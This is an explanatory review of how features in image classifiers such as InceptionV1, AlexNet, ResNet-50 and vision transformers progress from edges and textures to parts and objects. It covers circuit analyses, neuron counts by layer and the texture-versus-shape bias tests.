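A Gabor filter's response depends on the exact position of the edge. If the edge moves by the width of one band, light falls where the weights favour dark, the sum turns negative and the network sets it to zero. But Gabor filters almost always come in pairs with opposite weights. If one filter's sum is s, its partner's is −s, and adding the two after the network has removed the negative one gives

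max(s, 0) + max(−s, 0) = |s|

A neuron in conv2d1 that adds both filters therefore responds to the edge whichever side is dark, and over a wider range of positions. Such neurons also add filters at slightly different angles. They are called complex Gabor neurons, after the complex cells in animals' visual cortex. Conv2d1's filters each cover a single position, so they can add channels together but can't combine features from different positions.

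The first shapes and textures appear in conv2d2, which has 3×3 filters. About a quarter of its neurons respond to a single longish line. Others respond to tiny curves and corners, and one responds to a very small circle. The textures include hatching and fine and coarse grains.

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows how the small circle neuron forms. It has positive weights for edges all the way round the centre of the filter's window, each at right angles to a line drawn outwards from the centre. A neighbouring neuron takes the same kinds of edges and differs only in where each kind has a positive weight. Its edges run along the lines from the centre, so it responds to lines spreading out from a point.

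### A worked example

The same inputs can also produce either a texture neuron or a part neuron. Suppose four neurons each respond to a different quarter-arc of a small ring, and a neuron in the next layer takes input from a two-by-two window of positions. The next-layer neuron has 16 weights, one for each arc in each position. Each arc neuron's activation is 1 where its arc is present and 0 elsewhere.

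The first neuron has a weight of 0.5 for every arc in every position. The second has a weight of 0.5 for each arc in the position it would have in a ring, and −0.5 for the same arc in each of the other three positions. Both then subtract 1 from the total and set any negative result to zero.

| What is in the window | Same weights everywhere | Weights that depend on position |
|---|---|---|
| A ring | 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 | 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 |
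| The same arcs, each moved to the diagonally opposite corner | 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 | 4 × (−0.5) − 1 = −3, so 0 |
| The top-left arc in all four positions | 4 × 0.5 − 1 = 1 | 0.5 − 3 × 0.5 − 1 = −2, so 0 |
| Nothing | −1, so 0 | −1, so 0 |

The first neuron only counts arcs, so it is a texture neuron. It would respond to tightly curled wool as well as to a ring, and shuffling the arcs would not change its response. The second neuron requires each arc to be in the right place, so it could serve as a detector for the rim of an eye. Both give exactly 1 for the ring, so we could not tell them apart using only photographs of eyes.

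InceptionV1 has real counterparts of the second neuron. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* describes small curve neurons in conv2d2 that feed a small circle neuron in 3a through weights arranged in a ring. The curve neurons in 3b feed a large circle neuron in 4a, the next layer, through the same arrangement at a larger scale. The OpenAI team found that 3a's eye neurons form in a similar way, from early curves and the very small circle neuron in conv2d2. A few neurons have the inside-out arrangement in the table's second row. They respond to curves that face away from the middle, and the team named them evolute detectors.

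### Curves, boundaries and fur

The weights between curve neurons depend on position. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve neuron to a later one with the same orientation. The weights are positive along an arc and close to zero or slightly negative around it, so the later neuron adds up short stretches of curve that together form a longer one. Early curve neurons with the opposite orientation lower the later neuron's activation along the same arc. This pattern rotates with each curve neuron's preferred orientation.

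Texture neurons can also feed into neurons that detect structure. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) examines fifteen neurons in 3a that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth or coarse surface on the other, such as the tiny feathers of a hummingbird's head against a blurred background. Their strongest inputs from conv2d2 fall into two groups, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. When the researchers tested artificial textures, each group's combined response depended on how fine the texture was and hardly at all on its angle.

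All fifteen neurons use the same two groups and differ only in where the weights for each group are positive and where they are negative. That arrangement determines the angle each neuron responds to. Similar neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, between 29% and 33% of the way through each network.

Neuroscientists had suggested to Olah's team that animals might have high-low neurons like InceptionV1's. Researchers have since found a partial match in the visual cortex of mice. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) describes cells whose receptive fields have two parts, tuned to different levels of detail. One part responds to textures such as plumage, and the other responds only when a pattern is precisely arranged. The match is partial because InceptionV1's high-low neurons respond to textures on both sides,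 whereas these cells respond to a texture in one part and a fixed pattern in the other.

A change from fine to coarse texture often marks the edge of an object, although it can also occur within one, such as where brushed metal meets a shiny screen. In 3b, boundary neurons combine this clue with edges and changes of colour. Neuron 345, for instance, responds to vertical boundaries. Its weights for the high-low neurons are positive along a vertical line, and it makes little difference which side has the fine texture. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, eight of the 20 neurons in 3b with the strongest connections to the high-low family help to detect boundaries. Negative weights can also help by making a neuron respond less when a boundary crosses a region that should be continuous.

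Some neurons respond mainly to the absence of a feature. In 3a, nearly all the large weights into the black-and-white neuron are negative and come from colour neurons, so any strong colour suppresses it.

Some fur neurons in 3b are hard to classify as either texture or part neurons. Neurons in 3a respond to simple fur-like strokes, and the OpenAI team found 3b neurons whose weights combine these strokes in a converging pattern, like hair at a parting. If the team read the weights correctly, cutting a photograph into squares and shuffling them would destroy this pattern and much of the response. By the shuffling test, these neurons would be partly shape detectors, although most people would call them fur detectors and fur is a texture.

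By the end of 3b, the network also has neurons for eyes and crude ones for very small heads. Others still respond to something as simple as a patch of one colour surrounded by another.

### The sequence from textures to objects

The best-known description of the later layers is in the older notes that accompany *Feature Visualization*. These notes go through InceptionV1 from 3a to 5b and give examples from most layers.

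| Layer | What the 2017 visualisations show |
|---|---|
| 3a | textures |
| 3b | more complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | more complex patterns and the first parts: bookshelves, text, rivets, dogs' eyes |
| 4b | trees, fluffy rope, billiard balls |
| 4c | wheels, palm trees, houses, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | dogs' snouts, snakes' heads, primates |
| 4e | turtle shells, cat fur, ice cream and bread, sombreros |
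| 5a | candles, balls, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | mostly unreadable collages |

In announcing *Feature Visualization*, Google summarized this progression as edges, then textures, patterns, parts and objects, where the network uses each stage to detect the next.

The 2020 survey does not quite fit that order, because it found curves, circles and eyes in 3a, where the 2017 notes mention only textures. The difference probably comes partly from how the pictures were made. Most of the 2017 visualisations maximise a whole activation map, so anything that fits in the receptive field repeats across the picture, and a neuron for one short curve looks rather like a texture neuron. The notes warn that the pictures for 3a are tilings.

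The order describes when each kind of neuron first becomes noticeable, and earlier kinds persist in later layers. Layer 4e still has texture neurons, but they respond to more complex textures, such as cauliflower or bread. One 4e neuron responds to both turtle shells and fretted instruments, and another to both sombreros and satellite dishes. The objects in each pair look alike, which suggests that a neuron named after an object may still respond mainly to a shape or surface that the object shares with others.

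In 4a, whether a neuron detects a shape or an object can be a matter of judgement. Neuron 406 at first seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded at two other angles. In photographs, it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen from the side, which explained the extra angles. *Curve Detectors* concludes that the neuron is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and gives it as an example of how subjective such descriptions can be.

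### A car and a dog's head

One neuron in 4c responds to cars. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) synthesised a separate image to match the weights at each position of its filter. The images showed windows for the upper positions and wheels for the lower ones. The neuron is therefore a large-scale version of the worked example, with windows and wheels in place of arcs. An upside-down car should activate it much less than an upright one, and so should wheels placed beside window frames.

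The windows and wheels account for the strongest weights, but the synthesised image only summarises the weights. Voss and colleagues point out that if a position has positive weights for two unrelated things, the image may not show both.

The dog's-head circuit runs through four layers and deals with a harder problem, because a head can face either way. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues found that, over three layers, the network has separate neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set lowers the activation of the other. Neurons for a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side of the neck. The simplest solution would have been a neuron that adds up eyes, fur and snout wherever they occur, which Olah and colleagues call a "jumble". Such a neuron would work like the texture neuron in the table.

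A later neuron then adds the two sets together and responds to heads facing either way. Position still matters, because the weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions so the snout can fall at the same point in both cases.

The paper notes that eyes, fur and other pieces also reach the later head neurons by more direct routes that do not separate left from right. The weights therefore show that the network has the connections for a part detector, but not how much those connections contribute to the response to a real photograph. A head neuron could have carefully arranged inputs and still respond fairly strongly to a jumble of the same pieces, so measuring that contribution requires testing the neuron on altered images.

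The Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step in How the Human Brain Perceives Shapes* reports, from tests on AlexNet, that a network whose layers only pass information forward could, in principle, reproduce the human ability to join fragments into shapes. Neuroscientists have traditionally assumed that this ability needs feedback, so the finding removes an objection to the circuit account. But it is little evidence of how an ordinary classifier processes an image of a dog.

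### How firm the families are

The OpenAI team suspected that some of the families in its survey reflect real divisions in the network, but considered many others convenient groupings or had little confidence in them. Some neurons became the subject of whole articles, but the team inspected many others for only a few minutes. The uncertainty is greatest in 3b, where many neurons can't be described simply in terms of lines and colours and are not yet specific to any object. Some seem to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but also respond to many other things. The team estimated that it understood about 80% of early vision, but only about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons well.

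The tidy diagrams of weights also show selected examples. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance* notes that Olah and colleagues chose curve neurons with clean weights and even spacing to make the pattern easier to follow. Each neuron also has a long tail of small weights that nobody has examined closely, and *Visualizing Weights* notes that no one knows how much of the neuron's behavior they explain.

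Following an influence through more than one layer introduces another source of error, because researchers usually multiply the weights of successive layers and leave out the step that sets negative values to zero. This gives the wrong answer for boundary neurons. Suppose a boundary neuron has a weight of 1 for each of two high-low neurons, one that responds to fine texture on the left and one that responds to it on the right. A fine texture on the left adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The multiplied weights come to 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, as if the texture had no effect. But the second neuron's activation cannot fall below zero, so the boundary neuron's total rises by 1 in the real network.

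There is some evidence that the families aren't just a product of how people labelled the neurons. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance*, the researchers trained a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of sixteen rotated copies. They expected it to learn versions of the same families, and in 3b they found curves, boundaries and oriented fur again. The test is limited because the network was a very poor classifier and the same researchers judged whether the new neurons resembled the old ones.

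### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve neurons in 3b, the best-studied family, cover most orientations but not all. *Curve Detectors* reported two large gaps at the top of the range and smaller ones at the bottom. Other neurons, which each respond to curves at two very different angles, partly fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same five layers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the neurons' activations at one position, x, as a sum of learned features:

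x ≈ b + f₁(x) · d₁ + f₂(x) · d₂ + …

Each feature d is a fixed combination of neurons, f(x) is its strength in the image, and b is a constant. Training keeps most of the strengths at zero. Gorton's autoencoders had between two and eight times as many features as inputs. Layers 3a and 3b each divide into parallel branches, and the autoencoders covered only one branch in each. In 3b, that branch contained most of the curve neurons.

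Some features matched the known curve neurons closely. Others responded to curves at several of the angles where no neuron did. Gorton established this with the drawn-curve test that Cammarata and colleagues had used on the neurons, rather than relying only on how a few images looked. The layer already contained information about those angles, spread over neurons that mostly responded to something else.

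The autoencoder split a neuron that responded to two angles mainly into three features: a curve in each direction and a leftover double curve. Gorton suspected that the double curve was a failure of the autoencoder. She trained two more autoencoders with stronger pressure to use few features. The double curve weakened and the two single curves grew stronger, which supports her suspicion, although the double curve did not disappear.

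Neuron 376 in 3b is among the boundary neurons in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, but Gorton found that it prefers boundaries with fur on one side. Gorton's autoencoder appeared to separate it into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature at the same angle. It also split a conv2d1 neuron, which the 2020 survey had been unable to classify, into brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor features. Gorton calls the work a very early report and did not measure how common such cases are.

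The circuits above connect neurons to neurons, so they leave out any feature that has no neuron of its own. In 3b, the missing features include some of the curves that later layers could combine into circles.

### The same steps in transformers

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced connections between features in three vision transformers: a standard ViT, DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP. In all three, detectors for lines at different angles combined to form curve detectors, much as they do in InceptionV1.

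A filter in a convolutional network has separate weights for the top and bottom of its window, but a transformer's feed-forward layer applies the same weights to every patch, so its input has to include information about the patch's position. The 2025 paper found early features that respond to position itself. In one circuit, two layer 3 features, one for the bottom of the image and one for objects, combined to form a layer 4 feature for background at the bottom of the image. A colour feature in layer 2 influenced the object feature. In another circuit, several features for vertical position contributed to a detector of background at the top and bottom.

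These are selected circuits, and the backgrounds they detect are a long way from a wheel or a muzzle.

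## How does the mix of texture, part and object neurons change with depth?

The circuits in InceptionV1 show how a layer can build a texture neuron or a part neuron, but researchers chose many of those circuits because they were clear. Measuring how common each kind of neuron is requires labelling whole layers and counting. In the counts published since 2017, the mix generally shifts with depth from colours and textures to objects. The proportions vary much more between counts, and depend on the list of concepts and the score a neuron needs to be counted.

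### Counts in AlexNet

Zhou and colleagues made the most detailed early count, using an AlexNet trained to classify scenes from the Places collection. For each neuron, three people each wrote a short phrase describing the image patches that activated it most. Raters then judged whether the best phrase was valid, and if it was, the neuron counted as interpretable. The percentages below are shares of the interpretable neurons in each layer.

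| Layer | Interpretable | Colour | Texture | Part | Object | Material or scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 36 (63%) | 19 (33%) | 0 | 2 (4%) | 0 |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 45 (36%) | 53 (42%) | 0 | 22 (17%) | 6 (5%) |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 44 (18%) | 64 (26%) | 13 (5%) | 109 (44%) | 17 (7%) |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 19 (7%) | 72 (28%) | 17 (7%) | 127 (49%) | 23 (9%) |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 12 (6%) | 23 (12%) | 16 (8%) | 114 (59%) | 29 (15%) |

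Conv4 has the most texture neurons, but it is also one of the two largest layers. As a share of interpretable neurons, texture neurons peak earlier, in conv2. Their share of all neurons in a layer stays between 17% and 21% from conv1 to conv4, then falls to 9% in conv5. Object neurons therefore mostly replace colour neurons over the first four layers, and replace texture neurons only between conv4 and conv5.

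Part neurons are rare throughout. The first two layers have none, and even in conv5 there are seven object neurons for every part neuron.

The two object neurons in conv1 may be responding to patches of sky, which Network Dissection counts as an object. Few other objects fit in an 11-pixel window.

### Grass, sky and other objects

MIT CSAIL, where Network Dissection originated, has published the program's labels for several networks. One listing covers conv3 of a Places-trained AlexNet, though perhaps not the same trained copy that the human raters saw. Of its 384 neurons, 101 reach the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04. The program labels 57 of these as texture detectors, 31 as object, 7 as part, 3 as scene and 3 as colour. Textures make up 56% of these detectors, compared with 26% of the interpretable conv3 neurons in the human count.

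Only five of the 31 object neurons respond to things with a definite outline (three to skyscrapers, one to books and one to buses). The other 26 include nine for grass, seven for trees, four for sky and two for roads, with one each for water, sea, mountain and plant. Grass is a texture by the shuffling test. Trees and mountains are less clear because they have shapes of their own, although a "tree" neuron may respond only to foliage. Moving all 26 doubtful neurons to the texture group would raise it to 83 of 101.

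Most labels in the texture group, such as "grid", "zigzagged", "dotted" and "chequered", name regular patterns. Network Dissection's concept list thus puts many patterns under texture and some familiar textures, such as grass and sky, under object. This is because the texture labels come from a separate collection of texture photographs, whereas annotators outlined grass and sky as regions in photographs of scenes, alongside cars and buildings.

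People also find such cases hard to classify. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) includes a survey in which people explained features learned by sparse autoencoders. For a feature that an AI model had explained as water surfaces, some mentioned the ripples and others the colour, and one answer listed "water surface" as an object part. Answers varied similarly for a feature about branches, which people described by texture, by colour, or simply as tree branches.

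### Moving the cut-off

The mix of types depends on the cut-off, at least in the conv3 listing, although Zhou and colleagues' ranking of networks does not. With a cut-off of about 0.03, 49% of the detectors have texture labels. At 0.08, only 29 neurons remain, and 23 of them have texture labels. At 0.10, 13 remain, all with texture labels.

With a strict cut-off, conv3 would appear to detect only textures, while with a lenient one it would appear to detect a fairly even mix of textures and objects. Neither cut-off is equally strict for textures and objects, because the program scores them on different photographs with different kinds of labels.

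The usual cut-off is also easy to reach for some concepts. MIT CSAIL lists the conv4 neurons of an AlexNet after 1,108 training steps, and 166 of the 384 already reach it, covering 20 concepts. At least 18 of the neurons match "grass" with an IoU of 0.10 or more, higher than any grass neuron in the conv3 listing. Yet Zhou and colleagues, who trained their standard AlexNet for 300,000 steps, found that object and part detectors first appeared at about 10,000 steps. The program labelled the early grass neurons object detectors, but they presumably responded to something simple that lawns share, such as green or fine detail.

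Counting distinct concepts instead of neurons avoids some of this problem, because ten grass neurons then count as one concept. Between early and late training, the number of detectors MIT CSAIL found in conv5 grew by only about a sixth, from 88 to 102, while the number of concepts they covered more than doubled, from 29 to 64.

### Deeper networks

Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five architectures by the number of different concepts found in each. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, had the most. DenseNet-161, in which layers also receive the outputs of many earlier layers, was second, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG-16 had the most concepts relative to the number of neurons in the layer.

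The layers also differ in width, so depth is not the only possible explanation. When the researchers widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons, many more concepts appeared, although classification accuracy barely changed. Widening it further, to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons, added few. Some of ResNet's lead over AlexNet may come from its wider last layer.

Zhou and colleagues compared layers within AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on Places. In all four networks, later layers had more object and scene detectors than earlier ones.

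*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) counts the same six types of neuron in Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet. In one layer, 833 of the 2,048 neurons matched a concept. Of these, 394 were object neurons, 270 scene neurons, 154 texture neurons, 13 part neurons and 2 material neurons, and none were colour neurons. The object neurons covered 42 different objects, with about nine neurons for each.

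Parts make up 1.6% of that total, even less than in AlexNet. These counts probably understate the share of parts, though the counts alone don't show by how much. Late activation maps are coarse, so even a good detector of a small part may overlap poorly with the part's outline. A part also lies inside an object, and each neuron gets only one label, so a neuron that detects dogs' heads can be labelled "dog" if its activation covers enough of the dog. A shortage of part labels can't explain the low figure if the count used Network Dissection's list, in which about a fifth of the concepts are parts.

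### The effect of the training task

Networks trained on Places developed detectors for more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, and more of the detectors were for objects, even though ImageNet's classes are themselves objects. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to scenes being made up of objects. A network can recognise a bedroom by finding a bed and a lamp, so a separate detector for each is useful. A ResNet-18 they trained to caption photographs also developed many object detectors.

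Zhou and colleagues found a different mix in twelve networks trained without human labels, which had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. These networks were self-supervised, meaning that the answers to their training tasks came from the data itself. For example, a network might have to restore the colours of a grey photograph or put the shuffled pieces of an image back in order.

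The program's listings for three of them show how large the difference was. All three have 256 neurons in the layer examined, as does the scene-trained AlexNet, which has 102 detectors and 64 concepts.

| Training task | Detectors | Concepts | Typical labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the sound that goes with a video frame | 48 | 21 | banded, with a few heads and cars |
| Predicting the camera's own motion | 37 | 13 | veined, chequered |
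| "Learning by moving" | 60 | 16 | lined, sky |

The figures come from MIT CSAIL's listings for the sound network, the camera-motion network and the network that learned by moving.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that neurons come to represent whatever the task requires. The sound network had a few detectors for people and cars, which would be explained by the sounds they make. The network that restored colours had mostly texture detectors, and texture may be enough to guess that a lawn is green. It had almost no colour detectors because it only saw grey images.

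Smaller changes to training also shifted the mix. Dropout randomly switches off neurons during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Without it, AlexNet developed more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, though its accuracy fell only from about 50.0% to 49.2%. Starting from different random weights made little difference.

Zhou and colleagues also looked at how individual neurons changed when an AlexNet trained on ImageNet was trained further on Places. Of the 256 neurons in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed. One switched from white dogs to waterfalls, and two other dog neurons switched to horses and cows. The researchers compared the old and new concepts of the 117 and judged that 47 pairs shared a type of shape, 31 a texture and 18 a colour. Only 13 pairs were similar objects, and 8 had nothing obvious in common. A neuron labelled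 with one object can evidently come to respond to another that has a similar shape, texture or colour.

The progression from textures to objects occurs across layers, and a single neuron need not follow it as the network learns. During ordinary training, conv5 neurons didn't become texture detectors before becoming object detectors, although some changed from one object label to another. Two of them detected roads before one came to detect cars and the other aeroplanes.

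### ResNet-50 and the place of fur

More recent counts use an image-and-text model to choose the labels, so they do not need outlined photographs. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) take the images that activate a neuron most and crop each one to the part that contributes most to the activation. They use a version of CLIP to turn the crops into lists of numbers, average these, and look for the closest phrase in a set of concepts. They leave the neuron unlabelled if no phrase fits clearly better than an empty one.

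The method was applied to four layers of ResNet50v2, which has the same design as ResNet-50 but was trained for longer and is more accurate. Labels for colours and textures were relatively more common in the earlier layers, and labels for animals and objects in the later ones. Of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer, 146 were labelled "dog", compared with 34 for insects, 32 for food and 31 for birds. ImageNet has many dog classes, so we would expect many dog neurons if neurons come to represent what the task requires.

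Longer training also seems to move the mix towards whole objects. ResNet50v2, which was trained for longer, had more neurons for animals and fewer for animal parts than the original ResNet-50. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the komondor, a dog whose white coat resembles a mop. The original network used a mop-like neuron for both komondors and mops, while ResNet50v2 had a neuron specific to the dog. The deeper VGG-16 had a larger share of such high-level concepts than VGG-13.

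The concept list again affects the counts. It includes "fur texture" and "feathered texture" under textures, and "fur" and "feather" under animal parts, so a neuron that responds to fur could count as either, depending on which phrase lies closer to its images. A shift from "animal parts" to "animals" could therefore include some neurons for fur, and the category totals would not show this. The list also puts grass and trees under vegetation and sky under scenes, whereas Network Dissection would count all three as objects.

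The labels are weakest in the early layers, where they score little or no better than labels chosen at random. Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures for every concept on a list and measured the average response of 200 neurons in each of the four layers to each concept. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than any other concept's pictures do, and 0 if they activate it least. With the concepts from Network Dissection's dataset, random labels scored 0.51 in the first two layers, and SemanticLens's labels scored 0.53 and 0.54. CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 0.57 in the first layer but only 0.51 in the second, the same as random labels. In the last layer, random labels scored 0.09 and the two methods scored 0.45 and 0.49.

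Dreyer and colleagues suspect that these concepts don't suit early neurons. If a neuron responds to edges at one angle, pictures of "dog", "wheel" and "kitchen" will all activate it to a similar extent, and almost any label will look acceptable. The test did not score each type of label separately, so colour and texture labels might still fit better than average in those layers. But a precise percentage for an early layer is less reliable than one for the last layer.

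### Vision transformers

A vision transformer's architecture doesn't force simple features to come first, because attention reaches the whole image. Dorszewski and colleagues tested whether simple features come first anyway, using CLIP-Dissect to label the neurons in four transformers (12 layers of 768 neurons each) and in five layers of ResNet-50 for comparison.

The transformers share an architecture but were trained on different tasks. One was trained on labelled images, CLIP on images with captions, and DINOv2 on 142 million unlabelled images. The masked autoencoder (MAE) was trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

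All four followed much the same order. Colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in early and middle layers, then declined without vanishing. Objects and machines, and natural elements and organisms, were small categories at first and came to dominate. The images that activated the neurons most also grew more complex with depth, as scored by a program trained on people's ratings of complexity. In DINOv2, though, complexity peaked in the middle layers and dipped before rising again.

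The number of different concepts also rose, from fewer than 100 in an early layer to roughly twice as many in a late one. In the first layer of the transformer trained on labelled images, 19 neurons had the label "green". In late layers, most labels appeared only once or twice.

The mix varied with how each transformer was trained. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons had labels for activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. In MAE's middle layers, almost half had labels for textures and materials, which suits a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. DINOv2, which is self-supervised like MAE, had a very high share of labels for natural elements in its late layers and a steep rise in object labels in the last layer. The older finding that self-supervised networks mostly learn textures therefore doesn't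 hold in general.

When the researchers further trained three of the transformers to tell eight kinds of blood cell apart, colours and textures became more common, while objects, natural elements and activities became less common. Training on 200 species of bird made colours more common but left textures about the same. Both tasks reduced the number of different concepts in the late layers.

ResNet-50 went through the same sequence, but its middle layers had more texture and pattern neurons, while those of the transformers had more neurons for objects and natural elements. This fits the common view that convolutional networks depend more on texture. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the transformers were trained on different and mostly much larger datasets. The transformer figure is also an average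 over four networks, including MAE, which had a great many texture neurons.

The number of neurons the study kept in each layer also can't show whether some depths have clearer neurons than others. CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a label and a score, and Dorszewski and colleagues kept only those that scored above the mean for their own layer. If every score in a layer doubled, the same neurons would pass. With this threshold, the four transformers averaged between 309 and 331 kept neurons per layer, about two fifths of the total. The share in ResNet-50's layers was also close to two fifths, except in the first, where it was half.

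In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, people rated how interpretable neurons and sparse-autoencoder features were in three transformers, without knowing which were which. Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle. Some middle-layer features responded to things that took effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. A concept list of common nouns would miss these features, and a cut-off at each layer's mean would hide the omission.

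The mean cut-off has the advantage of labelling nearly the same number of neurons in every layer, so the number of concepts can't have doubled just because there were more labels to count. Dorszewski and colleagues report that a fixed cut-off would give DINOv2 more concepts than the other transformers but would not change the results by category. Those results still depend on the choice of categories, which group elephants, mushrooms and plants together and include no category for parts.

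### The words people use

Another way to avoid a fixed list is to let people write their own descriptions and count the kinds of words they use. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports these counts for the human descriptions used to train MILAN. For an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives fell steadily from 24.3% of the words in conv1 to 10.2% in conv5, while nouns rose from 37.5% to 46.0%. This is consistent with neurons responding less to qualities, such as "red" or "thin", and more to things as depth increases.

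The trend is weaker in other networks. In the AlexNet trained on Places, the share of adjectives fell from 26.8% to 17.6%. In a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, it started at 11.8%, rose slightly in a middle layer and ended at 8.6%. In DINO, the 2021 predecessor of DINOv2, it fell from 12.7% in the first layer to 4.4% in the fifth, rose to 9.3% in the eleventh and ended at 7.5%.

DINO's figures come from only 100 neurons per layer, with three short descriptions each, so a change of one percentage point represents about a dozen words. The drop over the first five layers is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the figures don't decline steadily after that.

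Adjectives are also an imperfect sign of texture. The adjective in "red objects" describes a colour, while textures such as "grass", "fur" and "stripes" are nouns. A layer full of fur neurons could produce as many nouns as a layer full of wheel neurons. The AlexNet figures support a move away from simple qualities, but they provide little evidence about whether textures or parts replace them.

### What a late layer keeps

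Studies of learned features find a similar order to the one in the neuron counts. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 24-layer version of CLIP and found colours and simple textures in early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes in the deepest. This order is a matter of proportion, though, and simple features also appear in late layers. In a DenseNet-121, *FaCT* (2025) shows late-layer concepts for both red surfaces and babies' faces, and an early-layer concept for small animals' legs.

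A late layer can retain much information about colour and texture even when few of its neurons are labelled for them. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) sorted images into categories by simple properties, such as warm colours or smooth surfaces. It then found each image's nearest neighbours, the images represented most similarly to it, at each layer of four networks. In the early layers of all four, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared its category. This figure fell substantially in the late layers of the two networks trained as classifiers, a vision transformer and the convolutional network ConvNeXt. It stayed high in DINOv2 and in iGPT, a transformer trained to predict images pixel by pixel. In one example, an image's nearest neighbours in DINOv2's late layers all had outdoor backgrounds, mostly green grass of a similar texture.

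Yet when Dorszewski and colleagues counted neurons by label, colour labels had almost disappeared by DINOv2's last layer. Both results can be right, because each neuron gets only one label in the count. A neuron labelled "sheep" might respond more strongly to sheep on grass than to sheep in a barn, and many such neurons together could preserve the colour and texture of the background without any of them being counted as a colour or texture neuron. Each transformer block also adds its output to its input, so information from early layers can reach the end without a late neuron detecting it again.

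Colour information can even become easier to read with depth if it concerns the usual colour of a kind of object. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to read an object's usual colour, such as yellow for a banana, from the activations of each layer. Accuracy tended to improve from the early to the middle layers, though in some networks it dropped again near the end. Recognition of the object itself improved with depth in every network. Layers that did better on one task also tended to do better on the other, and tests on grey images, where the colour was absent, suggested that the probes often relied on what the object was. A count of colour neurons would include a neuron for yellow surfaces but would miss a layer's information that bananas are typically yellow.

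## Do late neurons detect parts, or the textures that go with them?

A count of part neurons and texture neurons is only as accurate as the labels it is based on, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. A late neuron labelled "dog's head" might respond to fur, to any dark blob that resembles a nose, or to eyes, nose and ears arranged as they are on a head. Photographs of dogs' heads contain all three, so the top-activating images would look much the same in each case.

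Some neurons have two labels for this reason. Zhou and colleagues report that Network Dissection labelled one neuron in conv4 of a scene-trained AlexNet "crosswalk", while people described it as "horizontal lines". Network Dissection labelled another neuron in the same layer "chequered", while people described it as detecting windows. Testing the first neuron on a crosswalk whose stripes are vertical in the image would help settle what it detects, because a crosswalk neuron should respond and a horizontal-line neuron should not.

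In layer 3b of InceptionV1, the concept that best matched neuron 372 was "cat", but the OpenAI team thought the neuron detected whiskers that point left. Even "whiskers" may be too specific, since a few fine lines fanning out to the left might be enough to activate it.

### Texture against shape in whole networks

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. The usual account had been that classifiers combine edges into shapes such as wheels and windows, and those shapes into cars. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another, to make pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Given a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and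 its next two answers were a lemur and a swan.

The full test used 1,280 such pictures and 16 categories. Four networks classified them, as did people, who saw each picture for 300 milliseconds. The percentages below exclude the many answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
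| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Different training data can change this preference, even with the same architecture. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting, so texture no longer indicated the class. That network chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

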